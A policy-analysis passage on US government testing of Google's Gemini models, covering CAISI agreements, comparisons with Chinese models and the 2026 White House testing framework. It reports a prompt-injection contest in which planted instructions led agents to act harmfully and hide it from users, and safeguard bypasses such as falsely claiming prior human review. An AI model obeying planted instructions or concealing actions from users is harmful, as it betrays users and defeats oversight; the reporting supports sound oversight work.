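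Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, describes the outside testers as "specialist independent groups" in its general account of the testing, without naming them. In chemistry and biology, the testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users but gave others minimal help, and sometimes made things worse for them. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. They had tested a similar earlier version, and Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable.

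The report also shows why a US government tester would have been interested in Gemini. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older test set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but later analysis convinced the company that it had not. CAISI existed to check such judgments, but no US government check of these ones is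 on the public record.

In December 2025, Google signed a new memorandum with UK AISI and became more open about who tests its models. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the British body since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". The new memorandum extended this work to joint research, with access to Google's proprietary models, data and ideas. Research topics included monitoring a model's written reasoning, AI's emotional effects on users, and its possible impact on the economy. Isaac and Larter also named the private firms Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Google's models, including Gemini 3. They did not mention CAISI, but their list of firms ended with "and more", so it was incomplete.

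Anthropic's entry in the Future of Life Institute's comparison is a good reason to be cautious about inferring much from this silence. The entry lists UK AISI but not CAISI, although Anthropic had written two months earlier that CAISI had access to its systems at several stages of development. An American test can evidently take place without appearing in a summary of a particular model. Google may also have had tests that it agreed to keep confidential.

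Still, it seems most likely that CAISI was not regularly testing Gemini before release. Google repeatedly named UK AISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were publicising their work with CAISI. Disclosing regular CAISI tests would have let Google easily answer critics who wanted more outside scrutiny and show goodwill towards the administration. Occasional or informal tests, especially of released models, are harder to rule out.

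### Which American models CAISI compared with Chinese ones

CAISI's public reports on Chinese models are one place where tests of a released Gemini model might have appeared, because CAISI had to run the same tasks on American models to judge how far China was behind. The table lists the US models it named in the written results.

| Published | Chinese models evaluated | US models named for comparison |
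|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss and Opus 4 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 |
| Early July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5; Anthropic's Mythos Preview and several Opus models |
| Late July 2026 | Kimi K3 | None by name |

Gemini does not appear in any row. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of the first report, does not explain the choice of models. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks and found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

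In December CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind GPT-5 in hacking. It solved 40% of the challenges in Cybench, the public benchmark that the institute had used to test Claude and o1 in 2024, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In the political evaluation assigned by the Action Plan, CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

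CAISI combined DeepSeek V4 Pro's results from many tests into a single measure of ability, using a method from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model completes the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

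On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models released about two months earlier. CAISI's tests included private ones that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, which may explain some of the difference.

The calculation used 35 models, and CAISI's text does not list them all, so older or newer Gemini models could be among them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes in its notes on method how staff ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and DeepSeek, but does not mention running any from Google, which suggests that Gemini models were not included. That report also used 35 models for its overall comparison, and some of those scores may have come from earlier work.

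CAISI may have left Gemini out for a practical reason. For the GLM-5.2 report, it measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch off these safeguards in the public versions, so CAISI presumably needed the developers' help, and it had long-standing arrangements for this with OpenAI and Anthropic. But by July 2026 it also had an agreement with Google DeepMind, and it still did not name a Gemini model in the results. Gemini's absence from these reports is therefore poor evidence about whether Google had an agreement or whether CAISI was testing Gemini for other purposes.

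The last report in the table, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without identifying them in the text. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the American models averaged 28.5. Four publicly released closed models had completed the whole attack in earlier tests. One of the four could have been a Gemini model, but the description fits several OpenAI and Anthropic models just as well.

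### The contest result for Gemini 2.5 Pro

CAISI did help analyse one published set of results that included Gemini. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by Gray Swan. Participants tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both did something harmful and hid this from the user in its final reply.

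The contest covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three of the paper's authors worked at CAISI and others at UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but none worked at Google. CAISI wrote in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it had contributed to the method of analysis and would receive data from the contest. Dziemian and colleagues wrote that CAISI would get the full dataset, which would include both successful and unsuccessful attacks on a Gemini model. The paper shows that Gemini came last, but CAISI's post gives no results for individual models.

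This was not a government evaluation of Gemini. Gray Swan ran the contest, members of the public made the attacks, and nothing suggests that Google supplied special access. The figures also have limitations. Participants could see the conversation before the attack, which a real attacker usually could not, and they chose which models to spend time on. Most models ran without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three that kept it. It was also several months older than the Claude 4.5 models it was compared with. Still, the gap between 8.5% and 0.5% is large, and Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced a similar number of attackers.

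The result also matters for interpreting CAISI's first DeepSeek report, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the US frontier models it evaluated. Every US model in that report came from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than all the Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so the contest cannot show how Gemini would have scored in CAISI's. Still, leaving Gemini out may well have made US models as a group look more secure, though it could hardly have made the best US model look better than it was.

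## May 2026: Google DeepMind signs with CAISI

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. This was the first public confirmation that Google would let the US government test its models before release. It came just over 20 months after the announcement of the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, which seem to have similar main terms. CAISI gets access before and after release, and the company decides what to do about the findings. Neither side appears to have published the Google agreement, so it is hard to say much more with confidence. NIST's short announcement mostly describes CAISI's agreements as a group and never mentions Gemini.

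### What NIST announced

NIST wrote that CAISI would carry out pre-deployment evaluations and "targeted research" with the three companies. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow it to assess models after release. The agreements are meant to support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and to keep the government informed about what AI can do and about international competition in AI.

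NIST did not mention any right for CAISI to delay a release. If CAISI found that an unreleased Gemini model could break into a power company's network, Google could presumably release it anyway.

NIST's remark that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards describes what companies were already doing, and does not commit Google, which had only just joined them, to do the same. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* went further than NIST's text, reporting that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to provide models with few or no guardrails. Google's earlier outside testers had a version of Gemini that could still refuse requests, and CAISI may get the same one.

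The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", meaning facilities and computer networks approved for secret information. This could make the tests considerably better. The 2024 biology tests used questions about general laboratory skills as a stand-in for questions about weapons. In a classified facility, a specialist could ask about an actual weapon design and check the answer against secret data. Elsewhere, even writing down the question might reveal secret information. But Google staff without security clearance might not be allowed to know exactly what the model got right, which would make the problem harder to fix.

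Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in classified environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing and did not explain who would run it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2025 instructions put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may well lead the classified ones. Testers on a network with no link to the internet could not connect to Google's servers as usual, so Google might have to install a copy of the model on a government system. NIST did not mention whether Google had agreed to that.

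Evaluators from other parts of government "may participate" in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The institute set up the taskforce before it became CAISI, with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it included more than ten agencies, according to NIST. CAISI chairs it, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, describes CAISI as the government's "central hub" for testing models. Specialists outside the Commerce Department could therefore see an unreleased Gemini model, though NIST did not specify which agencies would.

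### How the terms compare with those of 2024

The table compares NIST's two announcements. "Not stated" means that NIST's public text omits the point, which the agreements themselves may still cover.

| Term | August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic | May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of access | Before and after release, for "major new models" | Before and after release; which models: not stated |
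| Safeguards | Not stated | Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards; whether these three must: not stated |
| Setting | Not stated | May include classified environments |
| Who may test | The US institute; other agencies: not stated | CAISI, with evaluators from across government |
| Feedback | The institute suggests safety improvements to the company | Evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce; how the company gets the results: not stated |
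| Role of the UK institute | Works closely with the US institute on suggested improvements | Not stated |
| Stated purpose | Joint research on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them, in support of safe and trustworthy AI | Assess capabilities and national security risks, encourage voluntary improvements and follow international competition |

Google's terms resemble those of 2024 in the most important respect, combining access before and after release with joint research. The clearest change is in the purpose. SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a summary of the 2024 announcement, links the first agreements to President Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments. In 2026 NIST instead cited Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

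Some of the other differences are smaller than they look. The 2024 announcement does not mention other agencies, but experts from four of them helped test a version of OpenAI's o1 that December that lacked some planned protections. The new text may simply describe what had become normal practice.

The British institute's absence from the 2026 text probably matters little for Google, which already had its own memorandum with UK AISI. Microsoft signed a British agreement alongside its American one. CAISI and UK AISI also kept working together and jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 that July. It is less clear whether Google's agreement lets CAISI share findings about an unreleased Gemini model with UK AISI, or receive British findings in return. In 2024 NIST had at least mentioned cooperation with the British institute on feedback.

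The missing definition of a covered model is a larger gap. "Major new models" was vague, but it gave OpenAI and Anthropic some reason to offer their main releases. For Google, NIST referred only to "AI models". Google releases Gemini in several sizes and updates them often, so it matters a great deal whether the agreement covers every significant update, only the largest model of each generation, or whatever Google chooses to offer.

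### Which agreements CAISI renegotiated

NIST wrote that the new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to reflect the administration's priorities. Reporters disagreed about which companies were in the earlier partnerships. Nextgov/FCW described a "renegotiated deal" between CAISI and the three new companies. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* also treated the earlier partnerships as agreements with those companies. If so, Google would have had a previous agreement with the US institute, and its apparent absence in 2024 and 2025 would need a different explanation.

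It is almost certainly wrong. In NIST's sentence, "which" refers to the earlier partnerships, and NIST had announced testing partnerships with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST called the agreement with Google "new". A spokesperson also told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (a 2026 Bloomberg report) and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* both interpret the announcement this way.

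NIST's March slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" among CAISI's partnerships. GSA is the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. If the number counts AI companies, CAISI already had one more memorandum than it had announced, and the third company could have been Google, Microsoft, xAI or another developer. But the number could just as easily count the three kinds of partner in the line, so the slides are too ambiguous to show that Google had signed by March. Still, they are a reason to think that 5 May, the date of the announcement, may not be the date of signing, which NIST did not give.

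By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to follow the same directives that shaped its new agreements. Google's terms are therefore probably closer to the revised memoranda than to the 2024 versions, though the five agreements could still differ in details such as the length of access or the treatment of safeguards.

### What the figure of 40 evaluations shows

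NIST also announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including evaluations of leading models that "remain unreleased". NIST did not name the models or their developers, so the figure does not establish that CAISI had tested Gemini.

The 40 may not all be pre-deployment tests, because "such" refers to NIST's previous sentence, which also covers assessment after release and "other research". NIST did not define an evaluation, so CAISI might count each model once or count a model's hacking and biology tests separately. NIST also did not say whether the total includes Chinese models.

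By early May 2026, the institute and CAISI had published reports on about seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, four versions of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. If CAISI counts one evaluation per model, it had kept the results of more than 30 evaluations private. That would fit what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about their continuing work with CAISI, most of which never led to a government report.

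Some of these evaluations could have involved Gemini. CAISI could have paid for ordinary access to a released model, or Google could have supplied one before the announcement. But OpenAI and Anthropic models could easily account for the total. Forty evaluations since August 2024 is about two a month, and both companies released models frequently during that period. The Bloomberg report in Claims Journal names only those two companies when it describes CAISI's pre-release work since 2024. CAISI had finished these evaluations by the day it announced Google's agreement, so the figure is also very weak evidence about testing under that agreement.

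The phrase "remain unreleased" does not mean that CAISI had stopped a release. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline said CAISI had not specified "which models have been stopped from being released", but NIST had not claimed to have stopped any. Developers often have unfinished models, and sometimes withhold finished ones for their own reasons. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations. Mythos could plausibly be one of the unreleased models, although NIST did not confirm this.

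### What Google and the other companies disclosed

Google revealed little about the agreement. Rozen and Godoy reported on the day of the announcement that a Google DeepMind spokesperson had told Reuters the company would provide access to its "proprietary models" and data. *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026) reports that Tom Lue, the company's vice president for frontier AI global affairs, confirmed the partnership on LinkedIn. Google declined to comment further to Reuters, and CNN and the BBC got no comment from it either.

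"Proprietary models" presumably means Gemini, not Gemma, whose models anyone can download. The spokesperson did not explain what "data" meant. It could be the results of Google's own safety tests, records of how people misuse Gemini, or something else. The wording closely resembles Google's description of its December 2025 memorandum with the British government, which covered both joint research and testing. The phrase alone therefore does not show what CAISI would receive before a release.

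Microsoft published a longer statement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, saying it would work with CAISI and NIST on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse a system and ways it can fail. Microsoft compared this to checking that airbags, seatbelts and brakes work in dangerous driving conditions. The two sides would develop datasets and procedures together so that other testers could repeat the assessments. Microsoft also argued that tests for national security risks have to involve governments, because bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI have expertise that companies lack. It promised to share what it learned.

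Microsoft's statement described the research in much more detail than Google's comment did, but it was no more informative about access. Microsoft did not say which models it would submit, when it would submit them or whether it would remove their safeguards. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, did name a model, writing that day that the company was working with CAISI to test GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model designed for defensive security work. xAI did not respond to reporters.

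Anthropic's earlier experience suggests what Google might expect. Anthropic had given CAISI released and unreleased models, along with detailed documents about known weaknesses and safety mechanisms. Rozen and Godoy report that CAISI found simple ways around those mechanisms, such as falsely telling the model that a human had already reviewed a request, or replacing some characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both. Internal documents let testers start with the weaknesses a company already knows about, so they find such flaws faster. The "data" Google mentioned could include similar documents, but the term doesn't commit Google to sharing them.

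### Why the agreements came in May 2026

Most news reports connected the agreements with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. According to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Anthropic described the model as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity, and the announcement worried governments, banks and utility companies. *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, also described growing alarm about Mythos among US officials. Google was an obvious company to approach next because Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the early-warning threshold for hacking in Google's own safety framework, though the officials' concern was not specific to Google.

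The White House was also considering compulsory testing. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in the week before the announcement, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. The options included a formal government review of new models before release. Some officials preferred to give the government first access but no power to block a release. A separate plan would have required the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

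These plans gave Google a good reason to sign. A company facing a possible compulsory review might well prefer to show that a voluntary one can work, especially if the voluntary one leaves release decisions to the company. This is an inference from the timing, since Google did not publicly explain its decision.

The Commerce Department had its own interest in the agreements. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described a dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides over who should evaluate AI models. One person called it a "knife fight". According to Lawfare, the national cyber director had proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Three new agreements strengthened Commerce's case that CAISI should keep the job, and NIST's announcement repeated that CAISI was industry's "primary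 point of contact" in government. CAISI also had a new director, Chris Fall, after his predecessor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the post within four days. No source shows that the dispute determined the date, but it would help explain why Commerce publicised all three agreements together.

The Reuters report in Insurance Journal explains the agreements less dramatically, as fulfilling a promise in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to work with companies on testing. This explains why CAISI wanted the agreements, but not why it took more than nine months to announce them.

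Mythos may have sped up talks that were already under way. The announcement came four weeks after Anthropic revealed the model, a short time for three companies to settle terms that include classified testing. Google had said in August 2024 that it was in discussions with the institute. It is difficult to judge how much of the agreement was a response to Mythos without knowing when the final talks began.

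Google may also have signed to help it win government business. In the week before the CAISI announcement, the Pentagon said that seven AI companies had agreed to provide their technology on its classified networks, and the BBC reported that defence agencies were already using Gemini. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the CAISI agreements were "political insurance" for businesses choosing an AI supplier. Anthropic's experience suggests that the agreements offer little protection. The Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even though the company had worked with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024.

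### The debate over voluntary, unpublished agreements

Within a week, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement had stopped working, and it later redirected to CAISI's website, Rozen reported for Reuters on 11 May. Commerce and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the removal, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found no public statement from Google, Microsoft or xAI. Removing the page did not cancel the agreements, and there was no sign that any of the companies had withdrawn. The public record of the agreements had depended heavily on that one press release, part of which also survives in NIST's emailed bulletin.

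Google's agreement with the British government shows that more openness is possible. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* is public. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it provides that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for government contracts. Such a clause would be useful in the United States, where the government was buying AI systems from some of the same companies whose models it was testing. The American agreement may contain a similar clause, but outsiders cannot check.

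There are good reasons to keep some of CAISI's work secret. A report explaining how to make Gemini attack a computer network could help criminals, and a company may be less willing to share an unreleased model if its competitors will read about it. These reasons apply much more to test results and technical details than to basic terms, such as which models the agreement covers, how many weeks of access CAISI receives and who sees the findings. Publishing these terms would reveal few secrets, if any. But the White House also withheld the testing framework it finalised in August 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

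NIST defended the form of the agreements, writing that CAISI had drafted them to be flexible enough for a rapid response to advances in AI. That flexibility has some value, since a contract listing the tests of 2024 might have made it harder to arrange CAISI's search for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year later. But an agreement can leave the choice of tests open and still guarantee a minimum period of access.

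Industry groups supported the voluntary approach. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, which lobbies for software companies, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right institution to bring developers together "on a voluntary basis". The article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* more directly opposes compulsory tests, arguing that they would slow American developers relative to foreign competitors and could help large companies use regulation against open-source rivals. It argues for tests developed by the market over those imposed by government, so it does not really defend CAISI.

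Critics object to a voluntary agreement mainly because Google can stop cooperating when cooperation becomes expensive. The record up to May 2026 is moderately encouraging, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the institute through the change of administration. But the flaws they had described publicly were fairly easy to fix. None seems to have been one that would have forced a company to give up or long delay a valuable release, which is when a voluntary promise would matter most. If Google withheld a model from CAISI, the public might never find out.

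Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that Congress had still not given CAISI a permanent legal basis. A law would not necessarily be enough, because CAISI also had limited means to use the access it already had. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. She thought the new partnerships might help by giving it more resources. They also gave CAISI three more companies' models to test.

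## June to October 2026: the White House takes a larger part in testing

On 9 June 2026, five weeks after CAISI announced its agreement with Google DeepMind, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order giving the director of the National Security Agency the final say on which new models are good enough at hacking to warrant early government access. The White House completed the resulting test framework in August but did not publish it. Google commented on a draft, but no public document shows that it joined. Nothing suggests that Google's May agreement with CAISI lapsed, though by October CAISI had no permanent director and three of its senior officials were reportedly about to move to the White House.

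### The halt to CAISI's public reports

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources in Amrith Ramkumar's Journal article said CAISI was to pause its public reports while the government put the new order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the Journal's article in *CAISI Letter*, which he wrote to the White House three weeks later.

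Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", a reply that neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was either partial or slow to take effect, since CAISI published its reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The GLM-5.2 report even included hacking results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reports that the office has stopped publishing its research. Perhaps the White House exempted reports on Chinese models at first, or the July reports were already too far along to stop.

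The halt had little effect on what the public knew about American models, because the office had not published a full pre-deployment report on one since its test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also welcomed the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. All his examples of useful reports concerned Chinese models, so the White House could have largely satisfied him without releasing anything about Gemini.

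Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* treats the halt as part of a pattern that includes the removal of CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April and the deletion in May of the web page about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements. It concludes that the American system for vetting models has little influence over what happens. The pattern is real, and it follows from CAISI's lack of its own legal basis. But a tester that cannot publish may still influence a developer privately, and outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI did.

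### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models.

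The framework applies to a "covered frontier model", which is any model whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the order leaves agencies to set. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and others. The 2023 order used a published amount of computing, which any company could compare with its own training records. A threshold based on ability is technically better because it can cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a large one that doesn't. But a company can't calculate in advance whether its model will cross a secret threshold, so the order lets developers ask the government about models they are still building.

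A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which are organisations that get the model early to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better defensive tools.

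The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose Google planned to give a new Gemini model to a group of power companies on 1 October and to the public on 20 October. The government could have it from 1 September, seven weeks before the public. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, so the time between government access and public release could be longer or shorter.

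Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could hand over its model two days before giving it to partners and still comply with the wording. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day period. A month is enough to run an existing set of hacking tests several times, but CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 showed that a flaw can look harmless until testers have had time to work on it.

The order does not name CAISI, but it requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, which includes CAISI. The order also doesn't specify whose staff run the tests. The NSA is the obvious candidate because it has the expertise and its director makes the decision. CISA's position is weaker. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's "gutting of agencies" had undermined trust in its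 capacity to oversee AI risks.

The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd reads this as leaving the choice to the NSA director, although the sentence on the director's powers more naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. Either way, the order does not require anyone to publish anything.

### Whether the government can delay a release

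Section 3 of the framework ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

The clause covers only section 3, however, and does not affect any other powers the government has. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that in June the administration used some form of pressure or authority to force Anthropic to disable a powerful new model on security grounds, a move they called unprecedented. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers consider how such actions might affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme.

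A company might share a model early to avoid a sudden order later, when customers already depend on the product. Or it might withhold the model for fear that early access would give officials a reason to intervene. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that participants could face more probing questions about how they design and train their models. It also noted that a collection of sensitive details about several companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

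According to the same briefing, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The definition already excludes models that could help someone make a biological weapon but are mediocre at hacking.

### The August framework and Google's part in it

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. A White House official said the framework was complete by then, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that this came only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. Those incidents included the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

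Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported on 4 August that the government had no plans to publish the framework. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) listed what the public and much of the industry still did not know, including which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay and who the trusted partners were. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A firm can hardly plan a release around a threshold it has never seen. Outsiders therefore know the framework mostly from what the June order required it to contain, but the agencies may have added terms or interpreted the order in unexpected ways.

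Google clearly helped to shape the framework. Axios reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the administration feedback on a draft before the deadline. There is much less evidence that Google joined. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Google among the companies whose representatives met officials to discuss the framework. Fortune named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending a meeting on 4 August, but not Google, although it did not present the list as complete.

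The accounts also differ on what the meeting achieved. Fortune reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, whereas Campus Technology noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both could be true if the companies agreed informally. It seems more likely than not that Google attended and raised no serious objection, but that falls short of a signed commitment. Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it takes part.

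The table compares the framework with the agreement Google already had.

| | Google DeepMind's agreement with CAISI, May 2026 | Framework under the June order, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Treasury, the NSA and CISA; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Risks tested | National security risks in general | Hacking ability |
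| Models | Not stated | Those above an unpublished threshold |
| Access before release | Yes; length not stated | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Access after release | Yes | Not mentioned in the order |
| Results | Evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to block a release | None announced | None under the order |

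The order neither mentions nor cancels the CAISI agreements, and the two arrangements can operate side by side. CAISI's testing is broader because it can cover biology and chemistry, which the framework leaves out, as well as a Gemini model whose hacking ability falls below the threshold. It also continues after release, when testers can look for flaws in the finished product.

The two overlap on hacking, and Google could have to submit the same model twice. The agencies may have avoided this by sharing the work. The NSA already belonged to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes CAISI as playing a role in the framework but does not explain what the role is. CAISI might run some of the tests, or only pass on what it learns under its own agreements.

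On 29 September, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed a voluntary White House accord with Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and other companies (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", the signatories promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check whether those controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

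The accord concerns a company's procedures, not government testing of its models. An auditor could find that Google had followed all its own rules without measuring whether Gemini can break into a bank's computer systems. The text said it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance, the Associated Press reported.

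### The request to test in America before Britain

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Ross Kelly's summary in the ITPro article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

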